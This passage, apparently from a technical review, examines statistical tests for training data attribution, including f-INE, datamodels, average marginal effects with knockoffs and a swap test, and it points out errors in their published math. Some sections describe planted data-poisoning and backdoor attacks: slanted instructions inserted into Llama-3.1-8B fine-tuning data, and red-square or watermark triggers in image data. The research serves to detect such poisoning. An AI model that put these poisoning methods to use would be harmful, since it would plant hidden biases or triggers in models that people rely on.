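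The likely reason is that the runs with and without an example were closely matched. Nguyen and colleagues appear to have trained both versions from the same starting parameters, and they removed an example by giving it zero weight in the loss, which can leave the batches otherwise unchanged. Two such runs may end with almost the same loss. If the correlation between their losses is $\rho$, the average effect has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/T$. But nearly all of the $T^2$ differences compare runs that don't match, so $s^2$ stays near $2\sigma^2$. This gives $r = \sqrt{T(1-\rho)}$, and with $T = 50$ the stated standard error is too large once $\rho$ exceeds 0.98. A correlation of just over 0.994 would produce an average p-value of 0.69 with no influence at all. (If the p-values actually came from the usual standard error for independent runs, a correlation of 0.72 would be enough.)

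The two errors act in opposite directions, and their net effect can vary between experiments. The high p-values on CIFAR-10 are therefore weak evidence that single images have no influence there. The low average p-value on MNIST with varied batches is also limited as evidence for Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that almost every training digit consistently influences every test digit. The same set of models trained on all the data can be used in every comparison, whichever digit is left out. If that set happened to have an unusual loss on some test digit, all 150 training digits would seem to influence it.

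A paired t-test on the final models would avoid both mistakes in the standard error. Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 across starting points, and removing an example raises the loss by an average of 0.01 across ten matched pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in the differences. The paired test gives $t = 3.2$ and a p-value of 0.01. An ordinary two-sample test on the same twenty losses gives a standard error of 0.045 and a p-value of 0.83.

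### Influence as the ease of telling two models apart

Panda and colleagues use hypothesis testing in a different way in f-INE, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. Imagine that someone tosses a coin to decide whether to delete a set of training examples $S$, trains a model, and reveals only its loss on a test example. A tester has to decide between two hypotheses:

$$H_0: \text{the model trained on all the data}, \qquad H_1: \text{the model trained without } S.$$

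The easier this decision is, the more influence $S$ has. (Membership tests, which try to find out whether a record was in the training data, pose the same problem.)

Let $P$ be the distribution of the loss over training runs with $S$, and $Q$ the distribution without it. For each type I error rate $\alpha$, the trade-off curve gives the lowest type II error rate that any test can achieve:

$$T(P,Q)(\alpha) = \inf\{\beta_\phi : \alpha_\phi \le \alpha\},$$

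where $\phi$ ranges over all tests, with error rates $\alpha_\phi$ and $\beta_\phi$. If $S$ has no influence, $P$ and $Q$ are identical, the tester can only guess, and the curve is $1 - \alpha$. If $P$ and $Q$ don't overlap at all, the curve is zero everywhere. Panda and colleagues call the curve itself the f-influence of $S$.

f-influence is a measure of effect size, not a p-value, because neither hypothesis here is that $S$ has no influence. Suppose that removing an example shifts a normally distributed loss by a tenth of its standard deviation. Comparing ten runs with the example to ten without it gives an expected z-statistic of 0.22, while 10,000 runs of each kind give 7.1. The p-value therefore depends on the number of runs, but the trade-off curve for a single run stays the same.

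### Two examples with the same average effect

A simpler way to deal with training noise is to average over it. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) treats the expected leave-one-out score as an average treatment effect, the quantity a medical trial estimates for a drug. Panda and colleagues object that an average can hide differences that matter to someone cleaning a dataset.

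In one example, removing training example A always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing B raises it by one point in only one training run out of ten, so the average effect is 0.1 points for both. Someone who plans to retrain once is better off removing A, because removing B will probably change nothing. Removing B is better if the plan is to train twenty models and keep the best, since the probability that at least one of them shows the one-point gain is 0.88.

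The trade-off curves can reflect this ambiguity. Suppose that accuracy also varies between runs, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1 points. These are the chances of detecting each removal from a single run:

| Type I error rate | Power for A | Power for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

A is easier to detect at the usual level and B is easier at the strict one, so the curves cross and neither example is more influential overall. The crossing depends on the noise. If accuracy didn't vary apart from these effects, removing A would always be detectable, and A would be more influential at every level.

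### Reducing the curve to one number

Panda and colleagues want a single number that can rank examples, and they get it by assuming a shape for the curve. If $P$ is a standard normal distribution and $Q$ is the same distribution shifted by $\mu$, each point on the curve satisfies

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Every point gives the same $\mu$, so one number describes the whole curve. Its sign gives the direction of the influence. For positive $\mu$, the power at level $\alpha$ is $\Phi(\mu - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha))$. At the 0.05 level, this is 0.26 for $\mu = 1$, 0.64 for $\mu = 2$ and 0.84 for $\mu = 2.64$.

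The argument for this shape comes from differential privacy, which limits how much a computation can reveal about any one record. Training consists of many small updates. Suppose a tester could observe all $k$ of them, and each had a Gaussian influence of $\mu$. The best test adds up the evidence from every update. The expected total grows in proportion to $k$ and its standard deviation in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$, so the influence of the whole sequence is at most $\mu\sqrt{k}$. For example, with $\mu = 0.1$ and 100 updates, the limit is 1. If the updates aren't Gaussian but each contributes only a tiny share of the evidence, a version of the central limit theorem makes the combined curve approach the Gaussian shape.

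The combined curve only bounds an example's influence on the finished model. A tester who sees every update knows at least as much as one who sees only the final loss, and later updates can undo the effect of an early one. The theorem doesn't show that the trade-off curve for the finished models is Gaussian, so two examples like A and B may have no ranking even though each gets a value of $\mu$.

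### Estimating the influence from one run

Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of training runs with $S$ and hundreds without it. f-INE replaces them with measurements from successive stages of a single run:

1. Train the model on all the data, including $S$, and train an auxiliary model in the same way from other starting parameters.
2. After each epoch, draw two random batches from the rest of the data, and add $S$ to one of them.
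3. For each batch, compute the dot product between each example's gradient and the gradient of the test example, and average these. The averages from all epochs form two sets, $O$ with $S$ and $O'$ without it.
4. Subtract a similar average for the auxiliary model from both.
5. For each possible threshold, let $\alpha$ be the share of $O$ at or above it and $\beta$ the share of $O'$ at or below it, and compute $\mu$.
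6. Report the $\mu$ with the largest magnitude.

The dot product in step 3, multiplied by the learning rate, approximates how much the test loss falls when the model takes one step on that example. Using these changes in loss instead of the losses removes the steady downward trend during training. Step 4 is meant to reduce the remaining dependence between epochs. The computation grows in proportion to the number of epochs, examples and parameters, as it does for TracIn, an older method that sums the same kind of dot products over training.

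The main model never trains without $S$, so f-INE measures how far $S$ pulls the model towards or away from a good prediction on the test example, not the effect of removing $S$. The two can differ a lot when examples are redundant. If 50 instructions all teach the same slant, removing one may change almost nothing, although its gradient still points the same way as the others. The gradient is therefore probably more useful than removal for finding all 50.

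### Mislabelled images

f-INE's scores are less sensitive to the training run than those of its competitors. In the experiment that swapped the positions of two images of the digit 1, the influence function for the first of them fell from 8.65 to 3.42, while its f-INE score fell only from 2.76 to 2.44, according to the conference poster by Panda and colleagues. They also compared the sets of examples that each method selected under different random seeds. The measure was the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union, averaged over pairs of runs. It was 0.938 for f-INE, 0.736 for TRAK (a method based on compressed gradients), 0.567 for influence functions and 0.564 for TracIn. For two lists of equal length, 0.938 means that they share about 97% of their entries, and 0.567 means about 72%. Consistency is not accuracy, though. A ranking by file name would score a perfect 1.

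Panda and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20% of the MNIST images, then ranked every image by its influence on its own loss, where mislabelled images should stand out. On average, f-INE found more of the mislabelled images than TRAK (by 13.85%) and influence functions (by 3.83%). On CIFAR-10 the margins were 10.21% and 14.04%, respectively. But f-INE beat TracIn by just 0.05% on MNIST, and the two were also comparable on CIFAR-10. Since TracIn uses no hypothesis test, most of the success on this task seems to come from the gradients collected during training.

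### Poisoned instructions

A second experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Panda and colleagues started with LIMA, a set of about 1,000 examples for teaching a model to follow instructions, and added 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion. After fine-tuning on the poisoned data, the model gave 40% more negative responses about Biden and 60% more about abortion than after fine-tuning on the clean data. The task was to find the added instructions from their influence on ten multiple-choice questions per topic.

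The baseline was LESS, a version of TracIn for language models that averages the similarity between gradients over training. For Biden, the top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the 50 poisoned instructions, compared with 44% for LESS and an expected 20% for a random ranking. The top fifth has over 200 entries, so deleting all of it would remove mostly clean data.

f-INE's scores also varied less between three training runs. Panda and colleagues divided the standard deviation of each instruction's scores by the absolute value of their mean, and on average over the whole dataset this ratio was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS. The ratio favours f-INE, however. If LESS gives an instruction scores of −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03, their mean is close to zero and the ratio is 2, although the scores hardly differ. f-INE always reports the largest $\mu$ it finds, which tends to keep its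 scores away from zero and the ratio low.

### The largest value over all thresholds

One poisoned instruction asked for a story in which Biden remembers his childhood, and the answer mixed warm memories with hints of cynicism. f-INE gave it a $\mu$ of 2.64 and ranked it in the top 10%, while LESS scored it 0.04 and missed it. The averages of $O$ and $O'$ were almost the same, but $O'$ had a long tail of high values where $O$ had none. Panda and colleagues present this as a case where comparing whole distributions detects influence that comparing averages misses.

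Under the Gaussian model, a $\mu$ of 2.64 means that the two averages lie 2.64 standard deviations apart and that a test at the 0.05 level would detect the removal with a probability of 0.84. Here the averages nearly coincide, so the model does not fit. The instruction resembles B, whose removal rarely had an effect but had a large one when it did. If a tenth of the values in $O'$ were in the tail and the rest looked like $O$, the same test would detect the removal with a probability of about 0.15.

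The tail is also on the unexpected side. In the algorithm, $O'$ comes from the batches without the instruction, and it is hard to see why leaving out a slanted text about Biden would bring a batch closer to the test questions about him. Each batch held 64 random examples, including on average about three of the other poisoned instructions about Biden, and an unusually large number of them could create such a tail. The labels may also have been mixed up, since the poster swaps $P$ and $Q$ in its definitions. In any case, one instruction is a small part of a batch of 65. If all examples had similarly spread dot products, the instruction's dot product would have to be about 21 standard deviations from the average to move the batch average by 2.64 of the batch average's own standard deviations.

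The formula for $\mu$ is least reliable in the tails. Above the highest value in $O$, the estimated $\alpha$ is zero and $\mu$ is infinite, so the program has to skip such thresholds or replace the zero with something else. The published algorithm doesn't specify which, and the choice can change $\mu$ considerably. If ten of 100 values in $O'$ lie above everything in $O$, replacing the zero with half a case out of 100 gives a $\mu$ of 1.3, while replacing it with one in a million gives 3.5.

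Taking the largest value over all thresholds also inflates the result when $S$ has no influence. Suppose the seven highest values include one from $O$ and six from $O'$, with 100 values in each set. A threshold just below them gives a $\mu$ of 0.77. If both sets came from the same distribution, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 12% of the time at this threshold alone, and the algorithm tries every threshold. The inflation may do little harm to a ranking, since every example goes through the same search. But to call a particular $\mu$ significant, an analyst would need the distribution of the maximum for examples without influence, which Panda and colleagues don't provide.

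The 100 checkpoints are also not a substitute for 100 training runs. They share one set of starting parameters, and Nguyen and colleagues found that differences in starting parameters were the greater source of variation. Each checkpoint also builds on the one before. An effect specific to that run can therefore appear at all 100 checkpoints and look like consistent evidence.

The experiments with planted errors show that f-INE can find suspicious data, but they don't compare its $\mu$ with the value from models retrained with and without the same examples. This comparison is possible for small models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues predicted average leave-one-out effects in a small network, and their predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.9 with the measured effects once they averaged over hundreds of seeds. However, every example needs its own set of retrained models, because models trained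 without one example provide almost no information about the effects of the others.

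## Training on random subsets of the data

A randomised experiment can use the same set of models to measure the influence of every training example. Suppose a researcher trains 1,000 classifiers, each on a random half of 10,000 images. About 500 of them will have trained on the dalmatian. Suppose also that their average loss on the sheep photograph is 2.1, that the average for the others is 2.0, and that the losses have a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference is then 3.2 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.002. The researcher can make the same comparison for each of the other 9,999 images without training any more classifiers.

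Only the random draw decides which classifiers train on the dalmatian, so no hidden common cause can link its presence to the loss. The standard deviation of 0.5 includes both training noise and the effects of whichever other images are in each half.

### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, ran this experiment on a very large scale. They recorded which training examples each model had used as a list of zeros and ones, $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and predicted the model's output on one test example from that list:

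$$f(x) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i x_i.$$

This linear function is a datamodel, and the weight $\theta_i$ estimates how much including example $i$ in the training subset changes the output. The output was the margin, the logit for the correct class minus the highest logit for any other class.

They trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one GPU. They fitted a separate datamodel for each of the 10,000 test images, using the same networks for all of them. The fits used the lasso. Without its penalty, a datamodel fitted to 300,000 networks predicted outputs for new subsets less accurately than a penalised one fitted to 10,000.

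On new subsets, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margin of 100 networks. That correlation pools all the test images, so it partly reflects the difference between easy and hard images. Predicting the output of a single network is much harder. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* shows that when the outputs of $R$ networks are averaged per subset, training noise divides the correlation of any predictor by $\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}$, where $\lambda$ is the variance of the training noise relative to the variance between subsets. With the $\lambda$ of 3.43 measured on CIFAR-10, even a perfect datamodel would have a correlation of only 0.48 with single networks.

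A datamodel provides weights but no p-values. Ilyas and colleagues left confidence intervals for the weights to future work, and warned that selecting the large weights and refitting them on the same data would give misleading intervals.

### A feature with a known distribution

Randomisation tests and knockoffs need a known feature distribution, and here the experimenter chose it. If each example enters each subset independently with probability $p$, its chance of inclusion is $p$ whatever else is in the subset. The conditional randomisation test is then exact and takes little compute, because the analyst can repeatedly redraw the dalmatian's column and recompute the statistic without training any more models.

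This test doesn't work with the subsets that Ilyas and colleagues drew. Each subset contained exactly 25,000 of the 50,000 images, so whether any one image was included is determined by which of the others were. Redrawing its inclusion given all the others would never change it. An experimenter can avoid the problem by including each image independently at random, or can test two images at a time by swapping their inclusions, which keeps the subset the same size.

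### The average marginal effect

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, toss independent coins, but with a probability that varies from model to model. For each model they first draw $p$ at random, for example from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and then include each example with probability $p$. Let $U(S)$ be the behaviour of interest in a model trained on subset $S$, such as the probability it gives to "dog" for the sheep photograph. The average marginal effect (AME) of example $n$ is

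$$\text{AME}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[U(S \cup \{n\}) - U(S)\right],$$

where $S$ is a random subset of the other examples.

In one of their simulations, $U$ is 1 if at least two of three particular examples are present, and 0 otherwise. Adding one of the three changes $U$ only if exactly one of the other two is present, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. This is 0.32 for $p = 0.2$ or 0.8 and 0.48 for $p = 0.4$ or 0.6, so averaging over these four values of $p$ gives an AME of 0.40. Each example's leave-one-out effect on the full dataset is zero, because the other two remain.

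If $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the AME in this example is 1/3, which is also the Shapley value. The two always agree for uniform $p$, because every subset size is then equally likely and the Shapley value weights every size equally.

Varying $p$ complicates the regression. Models with a high $p$ contain more of everything, so the inclusions of any two examples are correlated across models, and an irrelevant example can appear to have an effect. Lin and colleagues solve this by coding inclusion as

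$$X_n = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{v}\,p} & \text{if } n \text{ is in the subset,} \\[2ex] -\dfrac{1}{\sqrt{v}\,(1-p)} & \text{if it is not,} \end{cases} \qquad v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\right].$$

For every $p$, the average of $X_n$ is $p/(\sqrt{v}\,p) - (1-p)/(\sqrt{v}(1-p)) = 0$. The columns are therefore uncorrelated, and $v$ scales their variance to 1. In a linear regression with such columns, the coefficient of $X_n$ is simply the expected value of $X_n$ times the output $Y$. For a given $p$, this is

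$$\mathbb{E}[X_n Y \mid p] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{v}}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid p,\, n \in S] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid p,\, n \notin S]\right).$$

Averaging over $p$ gives $\text{AME}_n/\sqrt{v}$, so the regression recovers all the effects at once, up to a known constant. With the four probabilities above, $v$ is 5.2, and an AME of 0.40 corresponds to a coefficient of 0.18.

An ordinary regression would need more models than training examples. Lin and colleagues instead use the lasso and assume that only $k$ of the $N$ examples have a nonzero effect, with $k$ much smaller than $N$. The method also works if the remaining effects are small rather than zero. With $M$ models, the total error of the coefficients is then at most a constant times $\sqrt{k \log N / M}$ with high probability. The number of models needed for a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to $k \log N$. Doubling a dataset of 50,000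 examples raises this number by only 6% if $k$ stays the same. The best earlier method for estimating Shapley values needed a number of models proportional to $N \log\log N$.

The new rate doesn't apply directly to the Shapley value, because $v$ is infinite when $p$ can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. Lin and colleagues cut off both ends of the range of $p$, which introduces a small, bounded error.

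### Knockoff inclusions

Lin and colleagues use knockoffs to decide which effects are real. For every example and every model, they toss a second coin with the same $p$ and record the result as a fictitious inclusion that is not used in training. Because the inclusions are independent once $p$ is known, the second toss is a valid knockoff and is uncorrelated with the original.

The lasso then runs on real and fictitious inclusions together, along with indicators for $p$. Since the aim is to find examples that caused a behaviour, only positive coefficients count:

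$$W_n = \max(\hat\beta_n, 0) - \max(\tilde\beta_n, 0),$$

where $\tilde\beta_n$ is the coefficient of the knockoff. The threshold for $W_n$ follows the standard knockoff rule for a target rate $q$, but without the extra 1 in the numerator.

At a target of 10%, that 1 rules out lists of fewer than ten examples, so the standard rule is no use against an attack that involves five. Without the 1, the proven guarantee is weaker:

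$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{false selections}}{\text{selections} + 1/q}\right] \le q.$$

(The formula in the paper has the correct selections in the numerator, which must be a mistake.) This is close to controlling the false discovery rate when the lists are long, but it allows a much higher rate when they are short. At $q = 0.1$, a procedure that always reported only one irrelevant example would satisfy it, since 1/(1 + 10) is about 0.09, even though all its findings would be false.

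Lin and colleagues set $q = 0$ in their main experiments. This makes the guarantee empty, because $1/q$ is infinite, but the rule is still strict. It selects only examples whose $W_n$ exceeds the largest margin by which any knockoff beat its original. An irrelevant example is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of false selections is at most the number of heads before the first tail in a series of fair coin tosses, which is one on average.

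### Finding poisoned data

Lin and colleagues tested the method on attacks they planted themselves. In most of them, some training items carried a trigger, such as a small red square in the corner of an image, and a label chosen by the attacker. The model then gave that label to any test image with a red square. The method had to find the training items that caused each such error. The numbers of models below are calculated from the formula in the paper.

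| Data | Poisoned items | Models trained | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, imperceptible changes | 10 of 4,960 images | 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, red square | 50 of 50,000 images | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, red square | 20 of 49,970 images | 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
| Handwritten digits, wrong labels | 10 of 3,578 writers | 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% |
| ImageNet, watermark | 5 of 5,025 web sources | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
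| Amazon reviews, inserted sentence | 11 of 1,000 groups of reviewers | 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

Precision is high throughout. For the attack with 50 images, the figures correspond to a typical list of about 27 poisoned images and one clean one, consistent with the average of at most one false selection. But the method missed almost half of the poisoned images, so the attack might still work after the listed ones are deleted.

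Without knockoffs, the lasso found slightly more of the poisoned images in the two red-square experiments, but its precision fell to 88.3% and 79.9%. Comparing the average output with and without each item was even less reliable, with a precision of 28.5% for the 50 images and 5.6% for the Amazon reviews at the same recall as the lasso. This comparison treats the effects of all other items as noise, whereas the lasso accounts for them.

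Varying $p$ mattered even more. With the same number of models, recall for the handwritten digits was 78.9% when $p$ varied and 7.8% when it was fixed at 0.5.

The method could also tell attacks apart. When three attacks were present at once, each using 20 poisoned images, it identified the images behind a given attack with an average precision of 96% to 97%. A defence based on outlier detection put nearly all the poisoned images in one group, along with many clean ones.

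For the last two rows of the table, Lin and colleagues saved time by fine-tuning the full model briefly on each subset instead of training from scratch. On CIFAR-10 this took 7.9 seconds per model instead of 108.5. Fine-tuning also measures something slightly different, which is how far the full model forgets the examples that a subset leaves out. In the attack with 20 images, recall was only 0.8% with 2,500 fine-tuned models and 64.8% with six times as many.

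Grouping the data can reduce the number of models needed. In another experiment, data from 15 of about 307,000 Amazon reviewers was poisoned. Lin and colleagues first tested groups of 1,000 reviewers and then the individuals within the significant groups, using the same 1,588 models for both steps. They found 60% of the poisoned reviewers' data with almost no false selections, whereas testing all the individuals directly found none.

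### Swapping two training images

Mehrabi and Rossi applied their swap test to the networks from the datamodels experiment. The null hypothesis is that two training images have symmetric influence on the margin for a test image. All the subsets are the same size, so the test does not have to allow for asymmetric features.

The public release, *datamodels data* (2022), contains 10,000 networks trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, in addition to the 300,000 used to fit the datamodels. Mehrabi and Rossi used the fitted datamodels' squared prediction error as the score function and ran the test on the 10,000 additional networks, which make 5,000 pairs. For each combination of two classes, they drew 20 random pairs of training images and matched each pair with a random test image of a dog, for a total of 2,000 tests.

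All the tests reuse the same networks, so their results are dependent. Mehrabi and Rossi therefore used the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, a stricter form of Benjamini–Hochberg that controls the false discovery rate under any dependence. At a target rate of 20%, they report three discoveries, all for one test image and all with a p-value of 0.00005. Each discovery involves a pair of training images, one of which looks more like the test image than the other.

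These p-values don't appear to meet the criterion. For $k$ discoveries among $m$ tests, the largest of the $k$ p-values must be at most

$$\frac{kq}{m\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}\right)}.$$

With 2,000 tests the sum in brackets is 8.18, so the cut-off for three discoveries is 0.6/(2,000 × 8.18), or about 0.000037. A p-value of 0.00005 would pass only if there were at least five discoveries, and rounding can't explain the gap. (Counting each combination of classes once would give 1,100 tests and a cut-off of 0.00007, but the paper states that there were 2,000.)

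An exact calculation would remove this problem. A p-value of 0.00005 from Hoeffding's inequality means that the intact network had the higher score in either 2,337 or 2,663 of the 5,000 pairs. The exact two-sided p-value for a count that far from 2,500 in 5,000 fair coin flips is about 0.000004, well below the cut-off.

However, the result may have little to do with the two training images. In a robustness check, Mehrabi and Rossi tested one pair of training images on five test images, then replaced both training images with similar ones:

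| Test image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value, original pair | 0.0023 | 0.0026 | 0.0092 | 0.0173 | 0.2108 |
| p-value, similar pair | 0.0023 | 0.0026 | 0.0084 | 0.0188 | 0.2108 |

They read this as a sign that the findings are robust. But according to the p-value formula, the number of pairs won changed by one for the third and fourth test images and not at all for the others. The replacement images were in the training sets of a different random half of the networks. If exchanging two images affected many of the 5,000 comparisons, the counts should have changed by more than one.

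This is probably because the lasso gives most training images a weight of zero or nearly zero, so exchanging two of them hardly changes the datamodel's prediction or its error. The p-value then depends mainly on the test image and on how the networks are paired. This would also explain why the three discoveries share a test image and a p-value. It doesn't explain why that p-value is so small, since chance alone would produce a p-value that small for only about one test image in 230,000. Perhaps the two halves of the set of networks differed in some other way.

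Squared error is also an insensitive score for this purpose. The count would move by 163 only if the two images' effects on the margin differed by about two-thirds of the standard deviation of the datamodel's error. A more direct test would compare the roughly 2,500 networks whose training data included the first image but not the second with the roughly 2,500 whose data included the second but not the first. A difference of that size in their average margins would be around 20 standard errors.

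### Half the data and all of it

These experiments measure effects in models trained on random subsets of the data, and those effects can differ from the effects in a deployed model, which normally trains on all of it. Ilyas and colleagues explain why with two kinds of test image. A typical picture of a plane against a blue sky has many similar images in the training set. Large subsets always contain enough of these images that each gets a weight near zero, even if together they matter a great deal. Smaller subsets sometimes lack the whole group, and the datamodel then divides the group's effect among its members. The prediction for an unusual picture may depend on just a few training images. Small subsets rarely contain them, so the datamodel can't isolate their effect, and larger subsets work better.

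An example can therefore be significant in an experiment with 10% subsets but not in one with 50% subsets, even if neither test is wrong. For one test image, the largest weights from 10% subsets belonged to near-duplicates that the 50% subsets had missed. For other test images, the 50% subsets revealed near-duplicates that the 10% subsets had missed.

Lin and colleagues argue for smaller subsets because removing a single example from the full dataset usually has almost no effect. In the attack with 50 images, removing up to half of the training data at random did not change the poisoned prediction. In the attack with 20, they retrained the model without individual images and found that many poisoned images had about as little effect as clean ones. Influence functions ranked only two of the 20 poisoned images in the top 190. A search based on leave-one-out effects would have missed most of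 the images that jointly caused the error.

This is a good reason to use smaller subsets when looking for a group of redundant causes, but removing one of the examples found might not change the deployed model. In the simulation with three examples, the AME of 0.40 and the leave-one-out effect of zero are both correct. A similar gap appeared when Lin and colleagues removed the images their method had selected for 39 unpoisoned CIFAR-10 predictions and retrained on the rest. The average confidence fell, but the predicted label often stayed the same.

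There is direct evidence that results from half-size subsets also apply to the full training set for groups of examples. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 selected images from the full CIFAR-10 training set, retrained, and compared the change in margin with the sum of the removed images' weights. The correlation was 0.96. This doesn't validate the weight of any single image, because the smallest group had ten images and mixing small and large removals makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

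*MathaMAGICal* (2026) stays closer to the full dataset, checking attributions for language models by retraining with only a random 1% of the data left out. The median correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.99 in three of the four stages of training and 0.86 in the stage where the model first acquired the skill. These are again the effects of removing whole blocks of data.

Measuring single examples this way would take a lot of compute. With inclusion probability $p$, the variance of an estimated effect is proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$, which is large when $p$ is close to 1 because few models are trained without the example. Leaving out 1% of the data instead of half therefore takes about 25 times as many models for the same precision, and the effects themselves are likely to be smaller.

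## How sample size and estimation noise limit power

A test can detect an influence only if the influence is large compared with the noise in the test statistic. More observations reduce that noise in tests on features, and more training runs reduce it in retraining tests. For the swap test, Mehrabi and Rossi derive conditions that guarantee high power and show how much stricter these conditions become when the model is badly fitted.

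### When the swap test has power

The swap test compares the scores of intact observations with those of observations in which two features have changed places. Let $F$ be the distribution function of the intact scores and $G$ that of the altered scores. For each $u$ between 0 and 1, $F(G^{-1}(u))$ is the share of intact scores at or below the $u$-quantile of the altered scores. The ordinal dominance curve plots this share against $u$. If swapping doesn't affect the scores, the curve is the diagonal. If the altered scores tend to be higher, more than half of the intact scores lie below the altered median, and the curve rises above the diagonal.

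The area between the curve and the diagonal, counted as negative where the curve lies below, equals $1/2 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the intact observation has the higher score. According to Mehrabi and Rossi, a test at level $\alpha$ has a type II error rate of at most $\beta$ if

$$\left|\int_0^1 \left[F(G^{-1}(u)) - u\right]du\right| \ge \Delta + \tau_X, \qquad \Delta = \tau + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{n}} + 2e^{-n\beta^2}.$$

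Areas above and below the diagonal can cancel, so a poor choice of score function can leave the test with almost no power. Suppose the analyst scores a linear regression with normal features by its signed prediction error instead of the absolute value. Swapping two features with different coefficients widens the spread of the errors but leaves them centred on zero. The curve then lies below the diagonal on the left and equally far above it on the right, so $U$ stays near 1/2 however large the sample is.

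The last term of $\Delta$, which should account for random variation in $U$, is wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, $U$ is within $\sqrt{\log(2/\beta)/n}$ of $\pi$ with probability at least $1 - \beta$, but the proof inverts the inequality incorrectly and gets $2e^{-n\beta^2}$. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the published term is 0.0001 when it should be 0.055. When the published condition is only just met, $\pi$ is almost exactly at the cut-off for rejection, so $U$ is about equally likely to fall on either side. The power is then about 0.5 instead of the stated 0.9.

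### The bound for linear regression

Mehrabi and Rossi apply the theorem to a response $y = x^{\top}\theta + \varepsilon$ with independent standard normal features and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The score is the absolute error of a model with estimated coefficients $\hat\theta$. For an intact observation, the prediction error has variance

$$V = \sigma^2 + \lVert\hat\theta - \theta\rVert^2,$$

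the noise in the response plus the squared estimation error. Swapping features $i$ and $j$ changes this variance to

$$V + 2(\theta_i - \theta_j)(\hat\theta_i - \hat\theta_j).$$

The test therefore depends on how large the product of the true and estimated gaps between the coefficients is relative to $V$. If the model gives both features the same coefficient, the product is zero and the test has no power, even if the true coefficients are far apart.

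The resulting bound guarantees a type II error rate of at most $\beta$ if

$$|\theta_i - \theta_j| \ge M\,\frac{\sigma^2 + \lVert\hat\theta - \theta\rVert^2}{|\hat\theta_i - \hat\theta_j|}, \qquad M = \frac{2\tan(90^\circ\Delta)}{1 - 2\tan(90^\circ\Delta)}.$$

With 1,000 observations, $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$ and no tolerance, the published $\Delta$ is 0.055 and the multiplier $M$ is about 0.21. Correcting the mistake doubles $\Delta$ to 0.109 and raises $M$ to 0.53. The corrected bound is conservative because Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the effect of chance, and the actual power at $\Delta = 0.109$ is about 0.99. A tolerance of $\tau = 0.02$ would raise $M$ to 0.70.

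In their simulation, the ten features had coefficients 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and the noise in the response had standard deviation 1. They obtained $\hat\theta$ by adding normal noise to every true coefficient, then tested each pair of features on 1,000 observations at the 0.1 level. The table shows results for two pairs, averaged over 1,000 repetitions. The required gaps are for the pair with coefficients 1 and 5 and assume that the estimated gap equals the true gap of 4.

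| Estimation noise per coefficient | Average $V$ | Required gap, published | Required gap, corrected | Rejection rate, coefficients 1 and 5 | Rejection rate, coefficients 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.987 | 0.294 |
| 2 | 41 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 0.768 | 0.097 |
| 3 | 91 | 4.7 | 12.1 | 0.543 | 0.055 |

At the highest noise level, the true gap of 4 is slightly below the gap required by the published bound, and the test rejects about half the time. This is consistent with the bound marking a power of about 0.5. For coefficients 3 and 4, the bound requires a gap of 2.3 even at the lowest noise level, but the true gap is only 1.

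Part of the lost power comes from estimation error in $\hat\theta$. When the noise in each coefficient has a standard deviation of 3, the estimated gap between the features with coefficients 1 and 5 has a standard deviation of 4.2, so it can easily come out near zero. It can also have the wrong sign, but this reduces power less. Swapping the features then improves the predictions, and the test can still reject because it counts deviations in both directions.

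These noise levels are very high for a regression with ten features. Least squares would have a total squared error of 10, as in the top row of the table, if it were fitted to only about 12 observations. With 100 observations, the total would be about 0.11. But with 500 features and 600 observations, it would be about 5, which makes the required gap six times as large as for a perfect fit with the same estimated gap. An analyst with a fixed amount of data also has to split it between fitting the model and running the test.

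### The cost of a poor score function

This version of the test isn't very sensitive, even with a perfect fit. If $\hat\theta = \theta$ and $\sigma = 1$, the true and estimated gaps are equal, so the bound requires a squared gap of at least 0.53, or a gap of at least 0.73. An ordinary t-test on the same 1,000 observations would detect a gap of 0.13 with 90% power, although it relies on the linear model being right. Because the gap is squared, halving the smallest detectable gap takes about 16 times as much data in large samples, compared with four times for the t-test.

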